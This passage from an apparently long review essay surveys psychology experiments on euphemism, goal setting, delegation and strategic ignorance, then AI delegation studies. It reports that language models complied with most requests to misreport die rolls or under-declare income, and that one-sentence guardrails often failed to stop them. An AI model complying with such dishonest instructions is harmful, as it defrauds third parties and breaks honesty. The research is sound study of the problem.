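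The kind of goal may matter as much as having one. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) compared outcome goals, where people aim for a set result, with learning goals, where they aim to find out how to do something well. In laboratory and field studies, outcome goals led to more unethical behaviour, especially when they were difficult, while learning goals reduced it without harming performance.

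Outside the laboratory, Schweitzer and colleagues point to Sears, an American retailer that set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car repair shops. California regulators found in the early 1990s that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time. The company's chairman conceded that the goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". "Mistakes" is a euphemism, and at least some of the advisers who sold needless repairs probably saw that it was wrong. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues more broadly that goal setting causes systematic harm and that management scholars have overstated its benefits. Given the experiments, the claim about harm seems plausible when targets are hard and nobody checks what people report, but it is less well supported elsewhere.

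### How reliable this research is

Research on dishonesty has had serious data problems. Journals have retracted several papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a prominent researcher in the field, after investigators found irregularities in the data. Gino has denied misconduct. She was not an author of any of the five main studies here (on moral terms, euphemism, weak penalties, the name of a game and word-making targets), and none of them appears to have been retracted.

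The damage to the theory is less direct. Rees and colleagues cite at least eight papers by Gino and various co-authors in their argument that fading can explain unethical behaviour in negotiations. Those papers are not necessarily wrong, but a careful reader would want them rechecked. Some co-authors have started to do this. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #132*, one of them discusses a joint study of whether the presence of cash affects behaviour. The co-author still finds a substantial effect plausible, but accepts that replication may be needed to answer the question, and plans to release the data for others to examine.

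Some well-known findings have failed to replicate without any suspicion of misconduct. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues tested the finding that a moral reminder reduces cheating across many laboratories and could not reproduce it. Other findings have partly replicated. In *The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour*, researchers repeated two 1996 experiments on workplace ethics, this time with 2,218 participants. Situational factors affected people's intentions in the same direction as before, but the sizes of the effects varied considerably.

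Of the five main studies, the one on euphemism has the largest sample and probably deserves the most confidence. A game's name affects how people play in some settings, but the effect is inconsistent. The results on moral terms, weak penalties and targets are plausible, but each needs a large direct replication, ideally one that records what participants notice before anyone mentions ethics.

### What this means for "optimise retention"

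If the manager types "optimise retention" into her assistant, the phrase resembles the wording in these experiments in some ways. Like the Wall Street title, it uses business terms. It contains no moral language that might prompt her to think about ethics, so she is in roughly the same position as someone reading a neutral description in Butterfield's experiment. It also mentions a benefit to the company but not the people who are trying to cancel.

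But "optimise retention" is not yet a euphemism when she types it. "Enhanced interrogation" refers to a definite act, whereas nobody has designed the cancellation pages, and faster customer service would satisfy her request just as well. The phrase becomes a euphemism if she or the assistant later uses it to describe the four screens. The experiments on euphemism are therefore more relevant to how an assistant reports its work than to how a user asks for it.

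She also chose the words herself. In *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), Walker studies how a self-serving speaker can use agreeable terms to influence other people. The manager may have no such purpose and simply use the term everyone in her department uses. If managers who type "optimise retention" miss more problems than those who type "make it easy to leave, but give people reasons to stay", the wording may be a sign of what they were already thinking about, not the cause of it. To find out, researchers would have to assign the wording at random.

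The experiments on names and targets apply even less well to the manager's case. She has no fellow player whose next move she must guess, so the most likely reason for the Wall Street effect is missing. "Optimise retention" contains no number, which makes it closer to "do your best" than to "make nine words". "Cut cancellations by 20 per cent this month" would better match the goal groups. Even then, the students with goals did the work and reported on it themselves, while here the assistant does the work. Their behaviour is better evidence of what the manager might do if she were one point short of her own bonus than of what happens when people give a goal to a machine. Later experimenters tested that directly.

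The wording in the older experiments affected only people, but a typed request also affects the assistant. Given what Chen and colleagues found about instructions that stress business interests, "optimise retention" could lead to worse pages even if typing it didn't change what the manager notices.

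## Experiments on acting through another person

Suppose the manager with the subscription pages asks a colleague, instead of an AI assistant, to reduce cancellations, and the colleague builds the four screens of offers. Psychologists call this indirect agency, which means bringing about an outcome through another person or a machine. The manager, who hands over the task, is the principal, and her colleague, who carries it out, is the agent. Experiments with human agents are the baseline for any claim about machines.

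Few of these experiments measured whether the person delegating noticed an ethical problem. In some, other people rated or punished an indirect act, which measures how responsible they held those involved. In others, researchers counted how much money the person delegating kept.

### How onlookers judge an indirect harm

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which then raised the price, taking some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) turned the case into a short story for 150 people online. In one version, a company raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sold the drug to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. Readers who saw only the first version gave the company 6.85 on a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to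 10 (very unethical). Those who saw only the second gave it 5.05, although the patients ended up worse off. A third group saw both versions together and, on average, judged selling the drug slightly more unethical.

The same reversal appeared in stories about a property developer who left toxic waste on building land and a power company that turned down its pollution controls. But in all three stories the indirect version did more harm. Readers who compared the versions may have been reacting to that difference, such as $15 rather than $9, while still making allowances for the intermediary.

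Two further experiments fixed this by keeping the final price at $9 in every version. They also varied how much the first company knew and how much control it had. In one experiment, 518 people in Kentucky each rated one version. In the other, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four.

| What the company did | Average rating from people who saw one version | Average rating from people who saw all four |
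|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version of the scenario were more lenient towards a company that used an intermediary, even when it had arranged the higher price by contract. People who saw all four versions rated the company with the contract almost the same as one that raised the price itself. They were still more lenient towards a company that sold the drug and might not have known what the buyer would do. They rated it 1.36 points apart from the company that raised the price itself, compared with 1.60 points among people who saw one version. Comparing the cases therefore removed leniency only where the company's ignorance or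 lack of control couldn't justify it.

The leniency almost vanished when readers saw both cases together, which suggests that it came from a failure of attention. Someone who really thinks that a planned price rise is less wrong when another firm carries it out should say so most readily when comparing the two cases. Readers who see only the sale probably don't stop to ask why the company sold the drug when it could have raised the price itself. The law, which is meant to reflect a considered view, makes no such allowance for murder. As Paharia and colleagues point out, an American court can convict a mobster of first-degree murder for hiring a hit man.

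They also tested the explanation more directly with 142 people. One group read about a company that knew the buyer would raise the price, and rated it 4.40. Another group first read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, and rated it 5.42. A company that raised the price itself was rated 6.36. After giving their ratings, the first group also read about the possible motive and found it about as believable as the second group did. So they could recognise the motive when someone pointed it out, but apparently hadn't considered it on their own. However, suggesting a shabby motive also adds an accusation, which might have raised the ratings by itself.

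Comparing options side by side doesn't necessarily lead to wiser judgments. Paharia and colleagues acknowledge that it can make people give too much weight to whatever is easy to compare. People also sometimes still prefer indirect harm when they see both options. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated an experiment by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. In one story, a man who runs a transplant database wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver. He can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Participants compared the two options and on average still thought it was worse to lower the patient's score, though the effect was weaker than in the original experiment.

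Nobody in that story acts through another person, so the study was not a replication of the drug-price experiments. But its result makes it harder to believe that people judge indirect harm less harshly only because they haven't thought about the alternative.

In one experiment, Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people how likely they were to hire a cleaner for $7 an hour, or a cleaning firm that charged $6.50 for each hour its worker cleaned, when the minimum wage was $8. People who saw only one offer rated their likelihood of hiring the firm at 3.61 out of 10 and the cleaner at 3.05, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who saw both offers were more inclined to hire the cleaner directly. The firm was cheaper, so some people may have preferred it only because it saved them 50 cents an hour.

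In the other experiments, the researchers raised the ethical question themselves. What readers overlooked was a reason to be suspicious.

### Shifting blame to an agent who can choose

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let the victims of an unfair choice punish other players with real money. Four players share 20 points, each point worth about $2.40. Player A can choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 point each for two players called C. In the main version, A can also pass the choice to B, who can't refuse it. Afterwards, one of the Cs can give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

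On average, the Cs took 4.27 points from an A who chose the unfair split directly. When A passed the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, the Cs took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B.

This leniency doesn't seem to come from inattention. Each C decided in advance how to respond to every possible outcome, and so saw both the direct and delegated versions. Cs also had a sensible reason to treat the two differently, because B was free to choose. Of the 20 Bs who were given the choice, 12 chose the fair split.

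Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on this idea. A player is responsible for an unfair split to the extent that his or her move made it more likely. If A delegates and B then chooses the unfair split, A's share of the responsibility is

(b − u) / (1 − u)

where u is the chance of an unfair split before anyone moves and b is the chance that B will choose it. If b is smaller than u, A has made an unfair split less likely and bears no responsibility. In the main version of the game, 14 of the 36 groups ended with an unfair split, so u was about 0.39, while b was 8 out of 20, or 0.40. Delegating hardly changed the odds, and A's share comes to about 2 per cent. The Cs were harsher than this and aimed about a quarter of the combined punishment at A, perhaps because they expected Bs to be greedier than they were.

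Under the same formula, A can shift much less blame to a predictable agent. If everyone expects B to choose the unfair split, b is close to 1 and nearly all the responsibility stays with A. By this measure, the manager would have little excuse if her colleague built a trap every time she asked for fewer cancellations.

In this experiment, being able to delegate mainly changed who took the blame and made almost no difference to how often the split was unfair. When the Cs could punish, 38 per cent of groups ended with an unfair split if A had to decide alone, and 39 per cent if A could delegate.

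### Agents who have no choice

One reason to blame a colleague for not objecting is that he could have. It is less clear why anyone should get credit for using an agent who has no say.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested with 64 people whether acting through someone else reduces punishment. Player A had the right to split $10 with player C, but could first sell that right to player B, who couldn't turn down the deal. If A sold it for the full $10, B had nothing left to share, so C got nothing, just as if A had kept the $10. A fourth player could then reduce A's earnings. On average, these players took $5.22 from an A who kept the $10 and $4.30, about 18 per cent less, from an A who sold the right for $10.

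The players had decided on punishments for both versions, and the leniency also persisted among 24 people in a version designed to encourage reflection. But it depended on how Coffman set up the game. In a variant about taking money instead of keeping it, using a third party did not significantly change punishment. In another reworded version, punishment fell clearly only when A ended up with the whole $10.

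Intermediaries also reduce credit for good deeds. In a separate study by Coffman, people rewarded charitable giving less when the description drew attention to the charity between the donor and the recipients. Distance probably weakens the link people make between a person and a result, whether the result is good or bad, because a wish to excuse wrongdoers can't explain why anyone would be less grateful to a donor.

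In a version closer to using a tool, Bartling and Fischbacher let A hand the decision to a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, the Cs took 2.98 points from A. That was more than the 1.31 points they took when A had left the choice to another person, but less than the 4.64 they took when A chose the unfair split directly. The Cs can't have thought the die was at fault, yet they still punished A less for using it.

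### What principals do

How people judge a principal is only indirect evidence of how principals behave. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (*Self-Interest through Delegation*, 2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals divided money with a recipient over and over again. Each time, the principal either set the recipient's share personally or hired an agent to set it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

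Principals who hire repeatedly don't have to ask anyone to be selfish, because they can keep going back to an agent who gives little away. That may be why recipients did so badly here, while delegation made little difference to the victims in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, where A couldn't choose B. Bartling and Fischbacher explain Hamman and colleagues' result by saying that responsibility is spread, so the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. If they are right, the recipient loses out without the principal or the agent feeling fully to blame.

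People may also behave worse when they act through a go-between who only passes on messages and money. In a bribery experiment reported by Agencia SINC, a Spanish science news service, players negotiated either directly or through such a go-between. The researchers hadn't expected the go-between to matter, but one of them, Drugov, said that "their mere presence increases corruption". The go-between didn't disguise the bribe, so a weaker sense of guilt or responsibility is a more natural explanation than a failure to notice the ethical problem.

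An older result supports the same conclusion. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure told participants to give electric shocks to a victim. Paharia and colleagues describe a variant in which participants could direct someone else, who was secretly working with Milgram, to give the shocks. Participants were even more likely to comply in this variant. Milgram thought the extra distance from the victim reduced their strain. If he was right, they had recognized that something was wrong, because otherwise they would have felt no strain.

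### Choosing not to look

A manager who delegates work can also avoid finding out how her colleague did it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) ran the standard experiment on this kind of strategic ignorance. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* calls their paper arguably the most influential on the subject in experimental economics.

In the basic game, one person chooses between option A, which pays her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which pays them $5 each. Most people choose B, the fair option, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). In the hidden-payoff version, she still knows what each option pays her, but not what it pays the stranger. There are two equally likely possibilities, and she can click a button to find out which one applies, at no cost.

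| Option | She gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

If she doesn't look, either option gives the stranger $3 on average, so she might as well choose A and get $6. If she looks and wants to be fair, she will choose B when their interests conflict and A when they match. The stranger then always gets $5, and she gets $5.50 on average. Looking therefore costs her an average of 50 cents and gives the stranger an average of $2 more.

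Many participants didn't click to reveal the payoffs, and fewer acted fairly than in the basic game. Across their experiments, Dana, Weber and Kuang found that such excuses roughly halved the number of givers. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the hidden-payoff result in a double-blind experiment, in which the experimenters didn't know who made which choice. They also controlled for other explanations of why people stayed ignorant.

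The drop in fairness shows that not everyone who didn't click was selfish to begin with. Some would presumably have chosen the fair option if the screen had shown the stranger's payoff. They half-noticed the ethical problem, because the experimenters had told them that option A might hurt the stranger and they chose not to learn whether it would.

The manager's motive is less clear. Nobody has told her that there is an even chance of a trap in her colleague's pages, and reading them takes longer than a click. If she approves them unread, she may be avoiding an unpleasant discovery, or she may be short of time. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by offering some managers a bonus for fewer cancellations and keeping others equally busy without one. If strategic ignorance is the cause, the first group should open the pages less often.

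### An excuse or a blind spot?

In most of these money games, the instructions state the payoffs, so a player who takes most of the money knows what someone else loses. If people still behave worse through an agent, the agent must be affecting their behavior in some way other than hiding the facts. The games were also unlikely to detect ethical fading, which might be more common in an office, where nobody lists what each customer will lose.

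Dana, Weber and Kuang showed that people act more selfishly when they have an excuse, even if all the facts are visible. In another of their experiments, two people chose at the same time, and the stranger got only $1 if both picked the selfish option. Marginal Revolution reports that each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone who decided alone. Both players knew the stranger's payoff, but each could say that the other might have prevented the harm.

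People also seem to delegate to avoid blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, 17 per cent of As delegated when nobody could punish them, and 56 per cent did when the Cs could. Someone who delegates for fear of punishment must expect others to object to the result, so she can't have missed the problem altogether. Some As may have had other reasons, but a failure to notice the problem would not easily explain the difference between the two versions.

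On the moral-cost account, delegating could lower either the expected penalty or the damage to a person's self-image. In this game, people seem to have delegated mostly to lower the expected penalty. Delegating should have been popular even without punishment if it mainly protected self-image, but 66 per cent of As in that version chose the unfair split themselves. The risk that B would be fair may also have put some of them off delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim in which chance sometimes imposed a bad outcome and the recipient couldn't tell whether it had. Those who divided the money tended to hide behind that possibility, which suggests that they too cared about how others would see them.

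The best evidence for a blind spot comes from the drug-price experiments, but the people who failed to think about the company's motive were onlookers. A principal doesn't have to guess her own motive, so the onlookers' oversight better explains how she avoids blame when she uses an intermediary than why she would fail to see a problem herself.

Experience doesn't seem to make people less willing to accept delegation as an excuse. When Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play ten rounds with changing partners, the share of As who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. The Cs saw the results round after round and did not start punishing delegators more.

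## Experiments in which people tell a machine what to do

A human agent gets a spoken or written request and can refuse it. A program can also take its instructions as a list of rules, a set of examples to copy or a setting on a dial, and it won't refuse unless someone has built it to. In 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how these differences affect cheating. They found that the form of the instructions greatly affected how much people cheated. People made similar requests of human and machine agents, but the two kinds of agent responded very differently.

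### Four ways to report a die roll

The task was to report ten die rolls for one cent per point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to leave the reporting to a simple program. Some of those with a program wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others chose whether the program would learn from past reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

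In a second study of 801 people, those who had a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The results for people who delegated were nearly the same as in the first study.

| Way of reporting | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each of the ten rolls | About 95% |
| Rules | Said what the program should report for each face | About 75% |
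| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Picked one of seven positions on a dial | About 15% |

Everyone had the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. These total 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while ten sixes would earn 60. The dial set a target total from 35 to 60, and the program changed rolls at random until it reached that total. If the dial's positions were evenly spaced, the seven targets were roughly 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 cents. Anyone who set the dial above "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating, even for a gain of about four cents. People who reported the rolls themselves also counted as cheating if they inflated even one roll.

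However, it was easier to be dishonest by accident with the dial. Someone who picked one of its seven positions at random would be honest 14 per cent of the time, about the same as the 15 per cent the researchers found. But people weren't choosing at random. Neuroscience News reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the "maximize profit" extreme, whereas random choice would have put only one in six there. Köbis and colleagues' main findings also held when they compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The dial clearly increased cheating, but the drop in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent probably exaggerates the effect.

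The researchers hadn't expected so much cheating from the people who wrote rules. A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" states the lie explicitly and leaves no plausible deniability, yet about a quarter of this group cheated, compared with a twentieth of those who reported in person. One possible reason is that a single rule can replace several lies. A 3 came up four times, for example, so one false rule about threes replaced four false reports. Another is that participants may have thought the answer was up to them because the form asked what to report for each face.

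About half of participants delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the program took vaguer instructions, in the form of training data or a goal. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, those who chose to delegate cheated at very similar rates to those who had to. These results fit poorly with the moral-cost account, which predicts that people will prefer an agent that makes cheating more comfortable. People seem to have been tempted to cheat once they had the dial, rather than delegating because they already planned to cheat.

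### Does the dial hide the cheating or seem to allow it?

Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, attributes the result to plausible deniability. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, she contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. When the interviewer asked whether participants were aware of their moral responsibility, she replied, "Yes, absolutely," and pointed to how honest they were when they acted themselves and how much less honest they were when they set a goal. But this pattern doesn't show awareness, because someone who never connected "maximize profit" with false reports would have turned the dial the same way.

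There is also a more innocent explanation. Participants could reasonably have assumed that maximizing profit was allowed, because the researchers built the dial and wrote "maximize profit" on it. People who reported the rolls themselves were given no such option. To cheat, they had to enter a number that contradicted the roll on the screen.

The team repeated the dial experiment with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, so the effect didn't depend on how people understood the word "accuracy". But like the original labels, the new ones don't mention lying, and they present profit as something a participant may choose.

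In a later experiment, reported in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of reducing dishonesty. They told users how each setting would make the program behave, or added wording about the moral side of the choice. Only the added wording reduced cheating. Köbis told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that people are less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit".

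If people had cheated mainly because they didn't understand the program, the explanation should have made them more honest. Köbis and colleagues also asked a separate group what the program would do after learning from each set of examples. The most common answers were correct, which suggests that the original participants understood it too. So the dial probably doesn't encourage cheating by hiding what the program will do.

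It could still keep people from thinking of that behaviour as cheating. The label "maximize cheating" might remind people of an ethical issue they had lost sight of, or it might make an excuse harder to believe. It also tells participants that the experimenters disapprove. Researchers could tell everyone at the start that false reports are against the rules, while keeping the word "profit" on the dial. If cheating then fell sharply, many of the original participants had probably thought it was allowed. If it didn't, the researchers could ask people, before anyone mentioned honesty, to describe what they had just decided.

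Vagueness about how lies are checked can also encourage cheating. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people reported their own die rolls, and either a person or a machine checked for lies. With clear rules for checking, people cheated about as much under either. When a machine checked by ambiguous rules, they cheated more, and tended to be either completely honest or as dishonest as possible. They were uncertain about their chance of getting caught, p in the moral-cost formula. The people with the dial had no checker, and many cheated only partially, as if they wanted some of the money without feeling like cheats.

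### Instructions in ordinary language

In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, which is closer to how most people instruct an AI assistant than setting a dial. They did this once for a human agent and once for a chatbot, and also reported the rolls themselves. Before each of these three tasks, they saw short videos of honest, partly dishonest and completely dishonest reporting, so all three tasks came with the suggestion that cheating was possible. Afterwards they stated what they had expected each agent to report, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions.

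About 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for rules and far below the 85 per cent for the dial. In the die-roll task, there was no reliable evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans (p = 0.12). This is one of the two comparisons needed to learn whether AI makes a difference. However, the same people wrote instructions for both machines and humans, and some may have wanted to be consistent.

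Independent readers thought that 40 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, a larger share than the principals who wrote them reported, mostly because the readers found more requests for partial cheating. Some principals may have understated what they wanted, and some readers may have seen hints that nobody intended. A few principals may also have avoided thinking about what their own words meant, but the classifications can't show whether they did.

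The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. Honesty now benefited a charity that most of them strongly supported. On average, the 695 people in the final sample intended a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant and would cost the Red Cross roughly 0.7 cents for every dollar earned. The researchers note that such a reduction could still add up across a whole tax system. Readers who compared the instructions, without knowing which were for a machine, saw no difference in honesty.

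The manager who types "reduce subscription cancellations" makes her request in ordinary language but leaves the method open, as the dial did. Neither the 25 per cent nor the 85 per cent is a good estimate for her, because participants in the die-roll task could earn more only by misreporting, and they had just watched videos showing how. The manager could reach her target honestly, and she hasn't seen what the assistant might do instead.

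Köbis and colleagues mention a real case closer to hers, in which the FTC took action against a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into reviews with specific false details. Users didn't have to make up a lie themselves, and some may not have thought of their request as dishonest until they read the result, if they read it at all.

### What participants felt and noticed

Rahwan describes AI as a buffer, which implies that people who delegate feel less guilty or less responsible. At the end of each study, her team asked exploratory questions about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions, using seven-point scales, but "did not find any clear interpretation" of the answers. The main evidence for the buffer is therefore that people cheated more, which is also the behavior it is supposed to explain.

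None of the four studies measured moral awareness as an outcome. The first study did ask people to write down why they had delegated or reported the rolls themselves. If the team's released data include those answers, other researchers could count how many people mentioned honesty without prompting, and compare those who used the dial with those who used the rules. This measure would be imperfect, since a person can think about honesty without writing it down, but it would be closer to a measure of recognition than another count of inflated rolls.

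### What the agents did

The researchers gave the written instructions to 975 people and to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal had wanted. Both humans and models nearly always followed requests for honesty. When asked to cheat fully, the human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time across the die-roll and tax tasks. The models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

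Of the 390 principals in the die-roll study, 55 said they had wanted the machine to cheat fully. A model that complied with 98 per cent of such requests would carry out 54 of them, while human agents who complied with 40 per cent would carry out 22. Using the model would more than double the amount of full cheating, even though the principals would be no more dishonest. The models also complied with instructions meant for humans, and many humans refused instructions meant for machines.

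The human agents who refused gave up money to do so, which suggests they had noticed an ethical problem. But they refused by reporting the rolls honestly, and had no chance to raise the problem with the principal, as an office colleague might.

The team also tested four models with guardrails, which here were single sentences meant to prevent cheating. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Another described inaccurate reporting as dishonest, and the most forceful was a rule that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The team put each sentence either in the standing instructions, which a developer writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's message.

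In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat after any of these sentences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually kept cheating unless the outright ban was in the user's message. In the tax game, milder sentences in the user's message also produced mostly honest reports, except from Llama. The team had based the general reminder on the AI companies' ethics statements. Rahwan told Scientific American that the companies' own language "was not able to deter unethical requests". She also told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that the ban is impractical because someone who wants a model to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it.

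The team ran the guardrail tests on models it accessed in January 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of what an assistant would do now. The finding about people should last longer, because it doesn't depend on a particular model. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that draws on these experiments, still predicts that the use of AI agents will increase unethical behaviour, because developers currently design them to please their users. That claim about design needs retesting whenever the models change.

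In a smaller experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Many probably knew what they were choosing, since they had seen the agents' reports. They resemble the people in Hamman's experiments who kept hiring agents that gave away little money.

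In both the die-roll and tax studies that used written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do a similar task themselves in future than delegate it. Even among those who had cheated, most said the same.

### Taking extra time to involve ChatGPT

If people find it easier to be selfish through an AI, some should be willing to give something up to use one. Tontrup and Sprigman tested this in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025). Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 per cent did so anyway, and they gave away significantly less.

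The researchers also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program with no apparent agency followed the same steps, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from that of putting distance between giver and recipient. They conclude that many people see AI as able to take on moral responsibility and use AI to feel better about keeping more money.

Two other findings support the moral-cost account. Generous people were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT, which fits the account because a generous person has more discomfort to avoid, while a selfish one can keep the money without help. Participants who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, but this is weaker evidence because they may have shifted responsibility to ChatGPT only afterwards, as an excuse.

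Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. A simple difference in generosity can't explain the result, though, because the generous people used it more. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that AI can make people feel less bound by a norm, but almost no evidence that it keeps them from noticing one, because participants knew what the other person would lose, as did those in the money games with human agents.

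### Negotiating through a bot

People may also want a machine to use negotiating tactics they would hesitate to use themselves. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine an important negotiation, such as buying a house, and to rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Some expected to negotiate in person and others to program an agent.

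In the first study, with 741 people, those who imagined programming an agent approved of deceptive tactics slightly more than those who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 compared with 3.86). In the second, with 173 people, the gap was nearly as large (4.00 compared with 3.74) but not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was smaller. In both studies, among people who imagined negotiating in person, those with more negotiating experience approved of deception more. Experience made less difference among those who imagined programming an agent, with novices about as willing to deceive as experts.

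The scale counted several different tactics as deception. Hiding the most one is willing to pay is normal in a negotiation, and people rated tactics that withheld information at about 5 out of 7, compared with under 4 for misrepresentation. The questionnaire described each tactic openly, including one in which the agent "intentionally misrepresents" the user's goals. People who approved of it had read what they were approving, so a small increase in approval is not evidence of ethical fading. They were also only answering questions about an imaginary negotiation.

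A third study added a real negotiation. All 190 participants first said which tactics their agent could use, then negotiated for ten minutes with a program that they believed represented someone else. Those who met a tough opponent became somewhat more willing to let their own agent deceive, while those who met a fair one became less willing. The tough programs opened with very unfair offers and gave ground slowly, but they never lied. People's instructions to a machine can therefore reflect how someone has just treated them, even if they write those instructions calmly and in advance.

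### Experiments in which machines made people more cooperative

Mell and colleagues were partly responding to research that suggested the opposite. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) gave people a dilemma involving self-driving cars in which each person's interests conflicted with the group's. Participants cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves. The researchers found that programming made short-term selfish rewards less salient. The same effect appeared in an abstract version without cars.

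*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports experiments with 1,225 participants, in which people made more selfless decisions when they programmed a machine in advance. The researchers had expected machines to make people more selfish, based on earlier work on human intermediaries. "We were surprised by these findings," said Jonathan Gratch, who also worked on Mell's negotiation studies.

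*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a game in which six players try to avoid a shared loss. Each player starts with 40 units of money and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. Some participants played the game themselves, some chose one of five programs to play for them, and some set up their own program.

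| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People in person | 12 | 66.7% |
| Programs that participants picked | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that participants set up | 8 | 87.5% |

These percentages come from very few groups. Eight of the 12 groups that played in person succeeded, compared with 13 of the 15 that picked programs, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The programs that people picked provide somewhat better evidence. The program that never contributed was less popular than a model of human players predicted, and the one that always paid the maximum was more popular. The programs had only letters as names, so nobody was choosing a label such as "fair" or "selfish".

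*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 460 people played a similar game in groups of four, with a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. People who programmed an agent contributed something in more of the rounds than people who played in person. But when players could pay any whole amount from 0 to 4, groups that played in person reached the target 91 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for groups that used programs. People who played in person could see how close they were and adjust, while a program kept to its settings even if the group was about to fall just short.

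The groups then played an unexpected second game. Among people who had played through programmed agents, those whose groups had failed raised their contributions more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among groups that had played in person, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who programmed an agent may have treated a low contribution as a mistake, or may have decided in a "cold" state of mind instead of reacting to others in a "hot" one.

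### What could explain the difference

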